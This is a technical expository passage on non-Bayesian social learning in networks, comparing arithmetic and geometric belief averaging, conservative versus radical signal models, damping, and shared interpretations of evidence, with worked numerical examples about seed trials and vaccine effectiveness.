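Suppose two radical agents each have a doubt of 1 in 1,000, and one sees a high signal and the other a low one. If one agent had seen both signals, they would have cancelled and left its doubt at 1 in 1,000. Instead, the first agent's doubt falls to 1 in 9,000, the second's rises to about 9 in 1,000, and the average is about 4.6 in 1,000. The average rises because the high signal can remove at most the doubt the first agent had, while the low signal adds about eight times as much to the second's. An average of two different probabilities is always closer in ratio to the larger one.

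A lone agent gets rid of a wrong belief through runs of highs, each of which divides the doubt by 9. In a group, somebody nearly always sees a low. If ten agents share the same small doubt and average their updated beliefs, a single low among nine highs is enough to leave the doubt where it was, and all ten see highs only 11% of the time. In a very large group about a fifth of the members see a low in every round, so good and bad luck average out. The doubt then grows at a steady rate of

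log(1 + γ × (average R − 1)) = log(1 + 0.89γ)

which is positive for every self-reliance above zero.

The table shows the rates in between. In the calculation, members begin each round with the same small doubt, see separate signals, apply the rule with self-reliance γ, and then average the results across the whole group. With a self-reliance of 1, everyone adopts the average of all the updated beliefs. Kayaalp and colleagues proved that this calculation gives the exact speed of learning for accurate readers who pool in that way, and it also gives the growth of a small doubt for agents with any other signal model.

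| Separate signals per round | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.04 | −0.15 | −1.32 |
| 2 | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.83 |
| 5 | +0.07 | +0.20 | −0.09 |
| 10 | +0.08 | +0.29 | +0.33 |
| no limit | +0.09 | +0.37 | +0.64 |

In the last column, five radical agents who pool completely still learn the truth. With six, the rate becomes positive and the agents fail to learn it. At a self-reliance of 0.5, even two radical agents fail.

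Population biologists know this effect from species that live on several patches of land. *Global stability of an age-structured population model on several temporally variable patches* reports a result by Jansen and Yoshimura that a population can persist even if it would die out on any single patch, provided that it spreads its offspring suitably among them. In a network of radical agents, each member is like a patch on which the wrong belief would die out, and listening is like migration, which lets the belief persist. According to *Stochastic growth rates for life histories with rare migration or diapause* (2015), if patches have similar growth rates that vary randomly over time, a population with a little migration grows faster than it could on the best single patch.

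The effect of group size also appears in work on why organisms cooperate. In *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (2015), individuals with randomly fluctuating resources grow faster over time if they pool and share them. The advantage is proportional to 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of cooperators, so adding a second member gives half of the maximum advantage. The first column of the table follows roughly this pattern, but in the network the error grows instead of a benefit.

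How thoroughly the members mix matters for the same reason. An agent who listens little to its neighbours can eliminate its doubt during a lucky run before their doubts restore it. The simulation with high self-reliance seems to be an intermediate case, where most agents are nearly certain and the remaining doubt is concentrated in a few. *A mean-field theory for heterogeneous random growth with redistribution* (2025) similarly predicts that, when growth is spread over a very large number of sites and the growth rates also fluctuate over time, there is a phase in which the total is partly concentrated in a few sites.

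Radical agents are also harder to offset than negative ones. For a large network with low self-reliance to become certain of the truth, 84% of its members must be 60/40 agents if the rest are 90/10 agents, compared with 67% if the rest are 40/60 agents. But falling short of the required share does much less harm when the rest are radical. A group that is 80% conservative and 20% radical hovers at about 98% belief in the truth, whereas a large enough share of negative agents makes the group certain of the falsehood.

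### Accurate readers on the boundary

In most networks the members have different neighbours and therefore different doubts. Each round multiplies the list of their doubts by a random matrix. This matrix is the table of listening weights, with each person's self-reliance multiplied by their latest R. The typical growth rate of a long product of random matrices is its *Lyapunov exponent*. Small doubts die out if the exponent is negative and grow if it is positive. Furstenberg and Kesten proved in 1960 that a limiting rate exists under broad conditions, but there is no general formula for it.

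Jadbabaie, Molavi and Tahbaz-Salehi used the exponent in a 2013 working paper on how fast accurate readers learn, and Molavi (2013), in *Essays on Learning in Social Networks*, gives the proofs. For an accurate reader, the predicted frequency under the true state is the real frequency g, so the two cancel in the average of R:

average R = Σₛ g(s) × q_false(s) ÷ g(s) = Σₛ q_false(s) = 1

When members read the evidence accurately, the average of the random matrices is the table of listening weights. Applying this table leaves the group's total doubt unchanged when each member's doubt is weighted by influence. Because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, the exponent cannot be positive. Another theorem rules out an exponent of zero if the group's signals can jointly exclude every false state. Under that condition, the exponent is negative, so accurate readers learn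 exponentially fast in any finite, strongly connected network.

However, they have no margin. A conservative group's doubt would shrink even if every round were average, but an accurate group near certainty relies on the variation from round to round, and this variation shrinks as the group grows. For n well-mixed accurate agents with low self-reliance, the doubt shrinks at a rate of about

γ² × (variance of R) ÷ 2n

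For calibrated 80/20 agents the variance is 2.25, so a hundred of them with a self-reliance of 0.1 reduce their doubt by only about 0.01% per round once it is below about 1 in 2,000. At that rate, they need about 20,000 rounds to cut it tenfold. A hundred 60/40 agents need about 140 rounds, and a calibrated agent alone typically needs three signals.

Kayaalp and colleagues observed the same slowdown. They simulated accurate agents on rings of ten with two, three, four or six neighbours each, and the agents with more neighbours learned more slowly. The researchers also found that one member can hold back everyone else. If an agent learns almost nothing from its own signals but has a self-reliance of 0.99, its remaining doubt keeps spreading to the others. Nobody's doubt can then shrink by more than about 1% per round, however little attention the others pay to that agent.

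The ceiling on learning speed described earlier, γ times the influence-weighted average of the speeds at which members learn alone, comes from the 2013 work. Molavi uses this ceiling in place of the actual speed when asking who should receive the best information. If the members can be ranked from best to worst informed, the ceiling is highest when the best informed are also the most influential. If every member has some indispensable piece of information, it is better to give the strongest signals to the least influential members, because their information spreads most slowly.

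Molavi argues that the ceiling very closely approximates the actual speed when no single signal is very informative. The absolute gap is small in that case because both speeds are tiny, but the ratio between them stays large. With equal influence and weak signals, the actual speed is only about γ/n of the ceiling. For the hundred calibrated agents above, whose signals are not weak, the ceiling is 0.083 per round and the actual speed is about 0.0001. The advice on who should be informed still holds for weak signals, because the actual speed also rises with the influence of well-informed members.

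### Damping the evidence

Liu and colleagues recommend listening more to neighbours to avoid overconfidence, but this does not fix a large network of radical agents. It lowers γ, which makes the growth rate log(1 + 0.89γ) smaller but never negative. Changing how strongly each signal counts does work.

*Damped updating* means raising R to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying it. With η = ½, for example, a 90/10 agent multiplies or divides its odds by 3 instead of 9. An agent helps a large network towards certainty if its damped ratio averages below 1, which for this agent means

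0.8 × 9^(−η) + 0.2 × 9^η < 1

This holds for every η between 0 and log 4 ÷ log 9, about 0.63. At the upper limit the agent multiplies or divides its odds by 4, as a calibrated 80/20 agent does, and below the limit it behaves like a conservative agent.

The average is lowest, at 0.8, when η is about 0.32 and each signal changes the odds by a factor of 2. So in a large network whose signals are right 80% of the time, nearly certain agents lose their remaining doubt fastest if they treat the signals as right two thirds of the time. Damping more than this only slows the process, since the average is still below 1, at 0.89, when η = 0.1.

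Damping cannot make a negative agent helpful. When η is small, R^η is roughly 1 + η log R, so its average is roughly 1 + η × (average of log R). For an agent who would learn the truth alone, the average of log R is negative, so a small enough η always brings the average of R^η below 1. For a negative agent, the average of log R is positive, so the average of R^η is above 1 for any positive η and rises as η grows. For the 40/60 agent it is 1.03 at η = 0.1, so heavy damping makes this agent almost harmless.

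Statisticians arrived at damping while studying a different problem, a lone learner whose models are all wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) proposes damping for cases where Bayes' rule does badly with a wrong model. Damping works there if η is below a critical value, and a procedure called SafeBayes is meant to find a suitable η from the data. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) uses a requirement called the central condition, which limits the average of (probability under a rival model ÷ probability under the best model)^η. This is the average of R^η when the true state fits best.

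The 2019 work also gives an example in which η above 1 speeds up learning, and the same can happen in a network. A 60/40 agent gives its signals less weight than is ideal for a large group, and raising its R to the power 1.7 lowers the average from 0.83 to 0.8. But an agent can't work out the best power without knowing the real frequencies.

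## The same agents when beliefs are combined geometrically

Arithmetic averaging revives wrong beliefs in a large network of radical agents, but geometric averaging does not. In the earlier example, opposite signals moved two radical agents' doubts from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 9,000 and about 9 in 1,000. The geometric average of their doubts is still 1 in 1,000, so the signals cancel, as they would for one agent who saw both.

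Changing only the combining rule reverses the ranking of the agents. Under arithmetic averaging, the standard conservative agent, with its 60/40 model, is the most useful ally against negative agents. When beliefs are combined geometrically, it is less useful than a calibrated or radical agent.

### Log odds add up

With two states, geometric averaging is an ordinary weighted average of log odds. Write Lᵢ for member i's log odds on the truth and xᵢ for the amount that the latest signal adds to them, which is −log R. If members mix their own updated belief with their neighbours' previous beliefs, as Liu and colleagues assume, then

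new Lᵢ = γᵢ · (Lᵢ + xᵢ) + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · Lⱼ

Now multiply each member's log odds by that member's influence weight, πᵢ, and add up the results, a step that *Learning without Recall* (2015) also uses for this rule. As with probabilities under arithmetic averaging, listening leaves this total unchanged. Only signals change the total, and member i's signal changes it by πᵢγᵢxᵢ. By the law of large numbers, the total therefore grows at an average rate per round of

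Σᵢ πᵢ · γᵢ · [ Dᵢ(false) − Dᵢ(true) ]

where Dᵢ(θ) is the divergence between the real signal frequencies and those that member i predicts under state θ. Listening also stops the members from drifting far apart, so they all follow the total. If the rate is positive, everyone becomes certain of the truth. If it is negative, everyone becomes certain of the falsehood.

With more than two states, the network settles on the state with the smallest weighted sum of the agents' divergences. A lone learner follows the same rule, using only its own divergence.

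When all members have the same self-reliance, its value affects how fast the network learns but not the outcome. The network of ninety conservative and ten negative agents, which failed under arithmetic averaging when self-reliance was high, now succeeds at any shared self-reliance between 0 and 1. If members differ in self-reliance, each member's evidence is weighted in proportion to their influence times their self-reliance.

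Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2015), in *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning*, proved a version of this result for agents whose signal models may all be wrong in different ways. Their agents pool the previous round's beliefs and apply their own latest signal in full, so the criterion does not depend on self-reliance. The weights also give every agent equal influence, so the criterion is an unweighted sum of divergences. With probability 1, every agent's belief in any state that does not minimise this sum goes to zero. An agent who receives a signal in only half of the rounds counts for half as much. The links may change over time as long as the network keeps reconnecting. The agents must start with some belief in the best-fitting state, and none may treat a signal that can occur as impossible.

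Geometric averaging never harms a group whose members would all learn the truth alone. If the true state fits best for every member, it also has the smallest weighted sum, whatever the weights. A network of radical agents therefore learns the truth at any size.

The converse fails, because members who would all go wrong alone can still learn the truth together. Suppose the new seed is only as good as the old one and wins half the time. One farmer thinks her trial plots handicap the new seed, so she expects it to win 50% of the time if it is better, 40% if it is equally good and 10% if it is worse. Her neighbour thinks his plots favour it, so he expects 90%, 60% and 50%. Alone, she becomes certain that the new seed is better and he becomes certain that it is worse.

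| State | Her divergence | His divergence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| No better (true) | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| Worse | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |

If they have equal influence and self-reliance, they both become certain of the truth, that the seed is no better. This works only if their errors point in different directions, which requires at least three states. With two states, negative agents all favour the same false one.

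Agreement also doesn't prove that the members were looking at the same fact. *Social Learning in Community Structured Graphs* (2023) reports that the usual rule brings all members of a network to a consensus even when different groups face different true states.

### What each kind of agent contributes

For the agents of the 2019 model, who see high signals 80% of the time, the contribution per signal is minus the average of log R. The next table gives the share of members of each type that a network needs to outweigh negative agents with the 40/60 model, whose average log R is +0.24. It assumes that all members have equal influence and equal self-reliance. The last column shows how fast the group's log odds on the truth grow, before multiplying by γ, with ninety members of the given type and ten negative agents.

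| Type | Average log R | Share needed | Growth with ninety such members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative (60/40) | −0.24 | 50% | 0.19 |
| Calibrated (80/20) | −0.83 | 23% | 0.72 |
| Radical (90/10) | −1.32 | 16% | 1.16 |

Conservative agents need a majority because each signal moves them and the negative agents by the same amount in opposite directions. At exactly 50%, the group's log odds have no trend, and its belief swings between near certainty of the truth and near certainty of the falsehood.

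Under arithmetic averaging, conservative agents needed a two-thirds share to bring a large mixed group to certainty, and calibrated and radical agents could not do so at any share. When beliefs are combined geometrically, sixteen radical agents can correct eighty-four negative ones. The radical agent's rare runs of low signals do less harm because, in log odds, a low signal subtracts only as much as a high one adds, and high signals are four times as common.

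The ranking depends on how strongly an agent's evidence favours the truth on average, not on whether the agent is conservative or radical. The 79/1 agent is conservative by Liu and colleagues' definition, yet it is enough for 7% of the network to be agents of this kind, because their average log R is −3.19. The 81/75 agent is radical but hardly responds to signals, so such agents would have to make up 97% of the network.

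Liu and colleagues' advice to be more conservative can therefore do harm here. A group of thirty calibrated agents and seventy negative ones learns the truth, since 0.3 × 0.83 is larger than 0.7 × 0.24. If the thirty follow the advice and shrink their models from 80/20 to 60/40, the whole group becomes certain of the falsehood. Damping helps only if the negative agents damp more than the others. If all agents raise R to the same power η, every contribution shrinks by the same factor and the outcome stays the same.

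### Influence instead of headcount

The shares in the table are really shares of influence. Suppose each negative agent has w times as much influence as each of the others. The headcount needed then becomes

w × 0.24 ÷ (w × 0.24 + contribution of each helpful agent)

| Influence of a negative agent (w) | Conservative | Calibrated | Radical |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third | 25% | 9% | 6% |
| equal | 50% | 23% | 16% |
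| three times | 75% | 47% | 36% |
| ten times | 91% | 75% | 65% |

A person's influence is proportional to their number of neighbours when listening is mutual, everyone has the same self-reliance, and each person divides the remaining attention equally among neighbours. The links in Liu and colleagues' simulation are random, so ten negative agents out of a hundred have about a tenth of the influence. In a star-shaped network, one central member listens to everybody, and the others listen only to themselves and to the centre. The centre then has half the influence, however many others there are. One negative agent at the centre exactly balances any number of 60/40 agents, and the group never settles. Calibrated agents around the same negative agent would learn the truth.

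Self-reliance can change what Ada and Ben learn. Ada has a quarter of the influence and a self-reliance of 0.7, and Ben has three quarters and 0.9. With his 95/60 model, Ben drifts from the truth only slowly, so Ada's evidence outweighs his and both learn that the seed is better. If Ben had the 40/60 model instead, Ada would contribute ¼ × 0.7 × 0.83 = 0.146 per round and Ben would take away ¾ × 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.164, so both would become certain of the falsehood. In this case, changing the order in which they update and listen would change the result. If they averaged each other's updated beliefs, self-reliance would drop out of the sum. Ada would then contribute 0.208 and Ben would take away 0.182, so both would learn the truth.

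If Ben ignores Ada, her evidence stops mattering. *Interplay between Topology and Social Learning over Weak Graphs* (2019) studies networks in which some groups send beliefs and others only receive them. Each receiving member ends up certain of one state, and which state that is depends only on the signals and models of the sending groups. Ben's log odds grow without limit, but Ada's own signals can keep her log odds only a limited distance from his. If his log odds favor the false state, she becomes certain of a falsehood that she would have rejected alone.

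Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Deception in Social Learning* that the same influence-weighted threshold determines when members who use false signal models can mislead a network. An engineer designing a network can choose the weights. *Optimal Aggregation Strategies for Social Learning over Graphs* (2022) uses the same difference of divergences to study which weights make errors rarest, and allows the real signal frequencies to differ from the agents' models.

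### Which rule has the better claim

Whether caution helps depends on the rule people use to combine beliefs, so it matters which rule a reasonable person would use. In *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2018) list conditions on how people combine beliefs and work out which rules satisfy them. They start from the usual assumption that people treat their neighbours' current beliefs as a full summary of what those neighbours know, which they call *imperfect recall*. They add *label neutrality* (renaming the states changes nothing) and *monotonicity* (if a neighbour becomes more confident in a state, so does the listener). A further condition, on how beliefs in different states affect each other, distinguishes the two rules.

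*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires a listener's relative belief in any two states to depend only on the neighbours' relative beliefs in those two. This condition leads to geometric averaging. *Separability* requires a listener's belief in a state to depend only on the neighbours' beliefs in that state, and it leads to arithmetic averaging. Both results need at least three states, because the conditions hold trivially with two.

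Suppose Ada gives "better", "no better" and "worse" probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, Ben gives them 10%, 10% and 80%, and the two beliefs get equal weight. Arithmetic averaging gives 35%, 20% and 45%, so "better" is 1.75 times as likely as "no better". Then both learn that the seed is not worse. If they rule out "worse" after averaging, the ratio stays at 1.75. If they rule it out before averaging, Ada has 67% and 33%, Ben has 50% and 50%, and the ratio is 1.4. With geometric averaging, the ratio is 1.41 in either order.

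However, geometric averaging violates separability. It puts the pair's belief in "better" at 35%. If Ben moves some of his belief from "worse" to "no better", giving each 45%, the pair's belief in "better" falls to 30%, even though neither person's own belief in "better" has changed.

Bayes' rule preserves ratios as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires, which favours geometric averaging. Molavi and colleagues show that fully rational people also combine log odds, for any kind of signal, if two conditions hold. Everyone must know the network, and whenever information can travel from one person to another by two separate routes, the second person must observe the first directly. Unlike geometric averagers, rational people also use older reports, sometimes with a negative weight to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

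Geometric averaging also gives the same answer whether people update on a shared signal before or after combining their beliefs, as Nedić and colleagues prove for their rule. Suppose Ada is at 90% and Ben at 20%, and both see a high signal that multiplies odds by 4. Geometric averaging takes them to 86% in either order. Arithmetic averaging gives 83% if they average first and 74% if they update first.

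Arithmetic averaging limits the damage any one member can do. Kayaalp and colleagues suggest that it can be more robust against attack, because no member can veto a state. Members who are badly wrong can also do damage without a veto. Suppose ten of a hundred members expect highs 1% of the time if the truth holds and 99% if it doesn't, and the other ninety have the 60/40 model. Each extreme member takes 2.76 off the log odds of the truth per signal, which is more than eleven 60/40 agents together add. Under geometric averaging, all hundred become certain of the falsehood. Under arithmetic averaging, belief in the truth stays around 65% in a large, well-mixed group with low self-reliance and the same proportions, because an extreme member can never report a probability below zero. So geometric averaging approximates rational inference better, but arithmetic averaging is safer when a few members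 are wildly wrong.

### When the rule matters less

If everyone reads their signals accurately, the choice between the two rules affects only the speed of learning. Molavi and colleagues show that both belong to a family of rules under which everyone learns the truth, provided that the group's signals can jointly rule out every false state and that the attention people give to others, if it fades over time, fades more slowly than 1/t.

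The rule must satisfy two further conditions. One is *homogeneity of degree 1*, which for a geometric average means that each agent's weights add up to 1. If they add up to 0.9, each round discards a tenth of the accumulated log odds, and a calibrated agent's odds stay around 4,000 to 1, so it never becomes certain. If they add up to more than 1, early evidence counts for more each round, and misleading early evidence can make the group certain of a falsehood.

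*Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan, 2018) studies an extreme case of excessive weights. Its agents each receive one signal at the start, then repeatedly treat their neighbours' beliefs as fresh, independent evidence, so they count the same signals many times. Beliefs concentrate on the state that maximises the product of everyone's initial evidence, with each person's evidence raised to the power of their influence. This is the group criterion with one draw in place of the long-run frequencies. Three calibrated agents who all listen to one another become certain of whatever most of their signals indicated, which is false 10% of the time.

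The other condition concerns *logarithmic curvature*, which measures whether a rule favours the neighbours who believe in a state or those who doubt it. The curvature is 0 for geometric averaging, which favours neither group, and 1 for arithmetic averaging, which favours believers. It is −1 for *harmonic averaging*, which takes the reciprocal of the average reciprocal and favours doubters. The theorem guarantees learning if the curvature stays between −1 and 1. Outside that range, some networks fail to learn.

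For calibrated agents, the difference is in how fast they learn. Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate (2014), in *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, proved that under geometric averaging of updated beliefs, doubt shrinks at a rate equal to the influence-weighted average of the members' divergences. They compare the network to a single observer who sees one member's signal per round, with each member seen in proportion to their influence. A hundred calibrated agents therefore learn only as fast as one alone.

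These agents learn much more slowly under arithmetic averaging than under geometric averaging. Kayaalp and colleagues show that if everyone pools updated beliefs completely, the arithmetic speed is minus the average log of the group's mean R. The geometric speed is minus the mean of the agents' average log R, which is always at least as large. For ten calibrated agents, the arithmetic speed is 0.14 per round and the geometric speed is 0.83. For a hundred, the arithmetic speed falls to 0.011 while the geometric speed stays the same. With a self-reliance of 0.1, the hundred nearly certain calibrated agents need about 20,000 rounds to cut their doubt tenfold under arithmetic averaging, but only 28 under geometric averaging.

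Geometric combination also limits the damage from an uninformed but self-reliant member, who can hold back everyone under arithmetic averaging. Kayaalp and colleagues simulated a network of ten that included such a member. When they raised self-reliance and kept influence the same, the geometric network learned as fast as before.

Oukaci and colleagues, whose theorem covers people with different and changing rules, also proved that any smooth rule satisfying their conditions is equivalent to a geometric average whose weights depend on the beliefs. For the two radical agents with doubts of 1 in 9,000 and 9 in 1,000, an equal arithmetic average is equivalent to a geometric average that puts 84% of the weight on the more doubtful agent. This extra weight is another way to describe how arithmetic averaging revives wrong beliefs.

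In one example, two engineers, two economists and two managers judge whether a project is viable. The engineers can detect technical flaws but not excessive costs, the economists can do the reverse, and the managers have weak evidence on both. All six learned the truth in 300 simulated runs of each arrangement. Their doubt fell faster when they all switched to harmonic averaging at round 10, because each member then followed whoever was best informed about each possible flaw.

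Oukaci and colleagues leave open whether their results hold when signal models are wrong but the true state still fits best for everybody, which is the situation of a network of radical agents. Geometric averaging passes this test at any size, and arithmetic averaging fails it in large networks. Harmonic averaging fails too, in the opposite way. In a very large group that pools completely, each round multiplies the odds on the truth, O, by

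(1 + A·O) ÷ (O + B)

where A is the average of 1 ÷ R and B is the average of R. For radical agents A is 7.22 and B is 1.89, so the odds rise only if they are already above 1 to 7, a belief of 12.5%. A group that starts above that level becomes certain of the truth, and one that starts below it becomes certain of the falsehood. Under arithmetic averaging the same group would hover around 87.5% from any starting point.

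## A network that shares its reading of the evidence as well as its beliefs

In the models so far, people tell one another what they believe but not how they read the evidence. Ada can raise Ben's confidence that the new seed is better, but he will still expect a better seed to win 95% of the time. In real arguments people also say what they would have expected to see, and this can change how a listener reads the next observation. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides model a network whose members share their signal models along with their beliefs.

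### Two networks and three steps

The model has one table of listening weights for beliefs and another for signal models. The tables can differ, because someone may trust their family about whether a vaccine works but learn from television what a working vaccine should achieve. In each round, every member takes three steps:

1. For each state, combine the neighbours' previous signal models by geometric averaging, and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.
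2. Combine the neighbours' previous beliefs by geometric averaging.
3. See a new private signal and apply Bayes' rule to it, using the signal model from step 1.

Signals stay private, and the newest one counts in full, as in Nedić and colleagues' rule.

The first step uses neither signals nor beliefs, so its outcome is fixed from the start. As with beliefs, geometric averaging is ordinary averaging of logarithms, so the differences between members shrink at a steady rate. Everyone ends up with the same signal model, the *common reading*, which is the geometric average of the members' original models. Each model is weighted by its member's influence in the network for signal models, called *interpretation influence*.

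Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that, with probability 1, everyone then becomes certain of the state whose predictions under the common reading diverge least from the pooled signal frequencies. These are the frequencies that each member actually sees, averaged with each member weighted by influence in the belief network, or *belief influence*. A lone Bayesian who saw the pooled data and held the common reading would reach the same conclusion. The proof assumes that both networks are strongly connected, that nobody begins by ruling out a state or a signal, and that one state fits strictly best.

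### Two communities judge a vaccine

In the paper's running example, two communities want to know whether a vaccine works. In each, 70% of people are vaccinated, so 70% of severe cases would be among vaccinated people if the vaccine didn't work, and fewer if it did. Each signal is a severe case in either a vaccinated or an unvaccinated person.

| | Vaccinated share of cases expected if effective | Expected if not | Judges the vaccine effective below | Share it really sees |
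|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | 30% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Community 2 | 5% | 80% | 36% | 30% |

Community 2 demands a nearly perfect vaccine. The vaccine's effectiveness also differs between the two places, perhaps because of different variants of the disease. It does nothing in Community 1 and prevents about 82% of severe disease in Community 2. Each community would reach the right verdict about its own situation if it learned alone.

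Suppose Community 2 has five eighths of the belief influence. If the communities share only beliefs, Community 2's conclusion narrowly prevails, and both become certain that the vaccine works. If they also share signal models, and Community 2 has 90% of the interpretation influence, the result reverses. Under the shared model, 6% of cases should be among the vaccinated if the vaccine works and 79% if it doesn't, so a share above 37% favors the conclusion that it doesn't work. The share in the pooled data is 45%, so both communities become certain that the vaccine does not work.

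Community 2 has more influence in both networks, yet its verdict does not prevail. Once Community 1 adopts the demanding standard, its cases count about four times as strongly against the vaccine as before, while Community 2's cases still favour the vaccine about as strongly as they did. Community 2 would need 83% of the belief influence for its verdict to prevail.

The group also becomes certain about ten times faster when it shares readings. But the speed depends only on how much better one state fits than the other under the shared reading, so fast agreement is not evidence that the reading is good.

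### When sharing readings helps and when it harms

Sharing readings cannot help people who are all already accurate, meaning that each member's signal model for the true state matches the frequencies that member sees. If the group's signals can jointly rule out every false state, sharing beliefs is enough. If they cannot, some false state makes the same predictions as the truth for every member, so the averaged predictions for the two states are also the same.

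Sharing a reading of the evidence can do harm when accurate members see different frequencies, because one common reading cannot match them all. Suppose the vaccine works in both places. In Community 1, half of the severe cases are among the vaccinated, which means it prevents about 57% of severe disease there. In Community 2, 5% of the severe cases are among the vaccinated. Each community's expectation for a working vaccine matches exactly what it sees, and its expectation for a useless vaccine is as before. If Community 1 has 90% of the belief influence and Community 2 has 90% of the interpretation influence, the pooled figure is 45.5%, above the dividing line of 38%, so both communities reject the vaccine even though it works in both places.

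When some members misread their own data, sharing readings can help or harm the network. Suppose one member misreads their data but a second would read the same data correctly. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that a network can then be built in which sharing beliefs alone leads everyone to the falsehood, while sharing readings as well leads everyone to the truth. In their construction, the first member has nearly all the influence over beliefs and the second has nearly all the influence over interpretation. However, if an accurate member dominates beliefs and someone who would misread that member's data dominates interpretation, sharing readings misleads a network that would otherwise have reached the truth.

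Both outcomes are possible in the vaccine example if the two communities see the same frequencies, with 40% of severe cases among the vaccinated. The vaccine prevents about 71% of severe disease. Community 1 interprets the data correctly, while Community 2 concludes that the vaccine doesn't work. If they share only beliefs, the population adopts the conclusion of the community with more belief influence, because the two readings are about equally strong. If they also share readings, belief influence stops mattering, because both communities see the same frequencies and weighting them differently doesn't change the average. The population then learns the truth as long as Community 2 has less than about 64% of the interpretation influence.

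The rescue theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. A group can be rescued even if every member misreads the data. Suppose highs occur 80% of the time. Ben, who has the 95/60 model, and the standard 40/60 agent both become certain of the falsehood, whether they learn alone or share only beliefs. But if they share readings with equal influence, their common reading is 78% highs in the true state and 60% in the false one, and both learn the truth. Ben expects too many highs from the true state and the other agent expects too few, so their errors largely cancel. Both learn the truth whenever Ben has between 24% and 90% of the interpretation influence.

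### Cautious readers as interpreters

The same calculation shows what a cautious member can do here. Suppose that everyone sees highs 80% of the time, and that some members hold the conservative 60/40 model and the rest hold the negative 40/60 model. Let w be the conservative members' combined interpretation influence. Under the common reading, the log odds of a high signal if the state is true are

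w × log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) + (1 − w) × log(0.4 ÷ 0.6) = (2w − 1) × log 1.5

and they are the negative of this if the state is false.

| Conservative members' interpretation influence (w) | Highs expected if true / if false | Growth of log odds on the truth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% / 42% | +0.19 |
| 60% | 52% / 48% | +0.05 |
| 50% | 50% / 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 48% / 52% | −0.05 |
| 10% | 42% / 58% | −0.19 |

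The common reading reverses at one half. At exactly one half, it makes the same predictions for both states, so the group learns nothing from signals. The threshold was also one half when members shared only beliefs and combined them geometrically, but in that case it applied to belief influence.

Suppose the negative members have 90% of the belief influence and the conservative members have 60% of the interpretation influence. If members share only their beliefs, everyone becomes certain of the falsehood, but if they also share their readings of the evidence, everyone learns the truth, typically reaching 99% belief in it after about 95 rounds. In the earlier models, a cautious member helped by adding her own evidence to the group's belief. Here she helps even if her beliefs have little influence, because the negative members come to read their own signals as she would.

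Calibrated and radical members are still more effective than conservative ones against the 40/60 model, since they need only 23% and 16% of the interpretation influence, respectively. Against someone as demanding as Ben, however, conservative members are nearly as useful as calibrated ones. The table shows how much influence members with other models need if the rest of the group shares Ben's 95/60 model.

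| Other members | Belief influence needed if readings stay private | Interpretation influence needed if members share them |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative (60/40) | 17% | 9% |
| Calibrated (80/20) | 5% | 8% |

If a 60/40 reader has 9% of the interpretation influence, the group expects a better seed to lose about 6% of the time, up from Ben's 5%. A loss then divides the odds on the truth by 6.7 instead of 8, which is just enough to reverse the outcome.

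Shared readings would help cautious members more if the group averaged its beliefs arithmetically, a case that Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides do not study. If the common reading is conservative, every member eventually becomes conservative, and the argument behind Liu and colleagues' theorem for all-conservative networks applies. The next table gives the share of influence that the first type needs to make a large, well-mixed group certain of the truth. The column for private readings assumes low self-reliance.

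| Types in the group | Readings stay private | Members share readings |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative (60/40) with negative (40/60) | 67% | 50% |
| Conservative (60/40) with radical (90/10) | 84% | 45% |
| Calibrated (80/20) with negative (40/60) | no share is enough | 23% |
| Calibrated (80/20) with radical (90/10) | no share is enough | no share is enough |

In the last row, a cautious member who expects 60% can pull the common reading below the real figure of 80%. Calibrated members cannot do this, because averaging their 80% with 90% always gives more than 80%. The common reading therefore stays radical however influential they are.

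Liu and colleagues also thought that people might adjust their signal models under social pressure. They suggest that negative members come to doubt their own knowledge when others' beliefs differ greatly from theirs. They advise being more conservative, but this leaves a 40/60 agent negative. Listening to other people's readings can correct such an agent, but it can also mislead an accurate one.

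### Signal models learned from data

The main limitation of the model, as Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides acknowledge, is that members revise their readings only through conversation. A group whose common reading is 42/58 can see highs 80% of the time forever without noticing that neither state predicts anything like this. The rationale for the assumption is that someone who doesn't know which state is true cannot tell which state's predictions the data should correct. But people who keep seeing results that contradict their expectations may well revise them, which would correct some misreadings.

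In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models*, Hare, Uribe and colleagues (2019) do let signal models respond to data. They compare an agent to someone who has a short time to roll each of several labelled dice, then receives an unlabelled die and has to say which one it matches. The agent learns its signal models only from the labelled rolls. In *A General Framework for Distributed Inference with Uncertain Models*, Hare, Uribe and colleagues (2020) point out that the network may become certain of a false state if agents treat frequencies estimated from so few rolls as exact.

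Their remedy is to judge each state separately. The agent divides the probability of its new signals, given the labelled trials for that state, by their probability given no trials at all. As new signals accumulate, this ratio settles at a finite value. A value well above 1 is a reason to accept the state and a value well below 1 is a reason to reject it. A value near 1 leaves the question open. With two possible signals, the ratio settles at

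(number of labelled trials + 1) × (probability of the labelled results under the real frequencies)

Suppose highs actually come 80% of the time. Eight highs in ten labelled trials give a ratio of 3.3, which favours the state, while two in ten give 0.0008, a clear rejection. Six in ten give 0.97, so an agent whose 60% estimate rests on ten trials stays undecided. With sixty highs in a hundred trials, the ratio would be 0.0002 and the agent would reject the state. A cautious estimate of 60% is therefore harmless when the agent knows how few trials support it.

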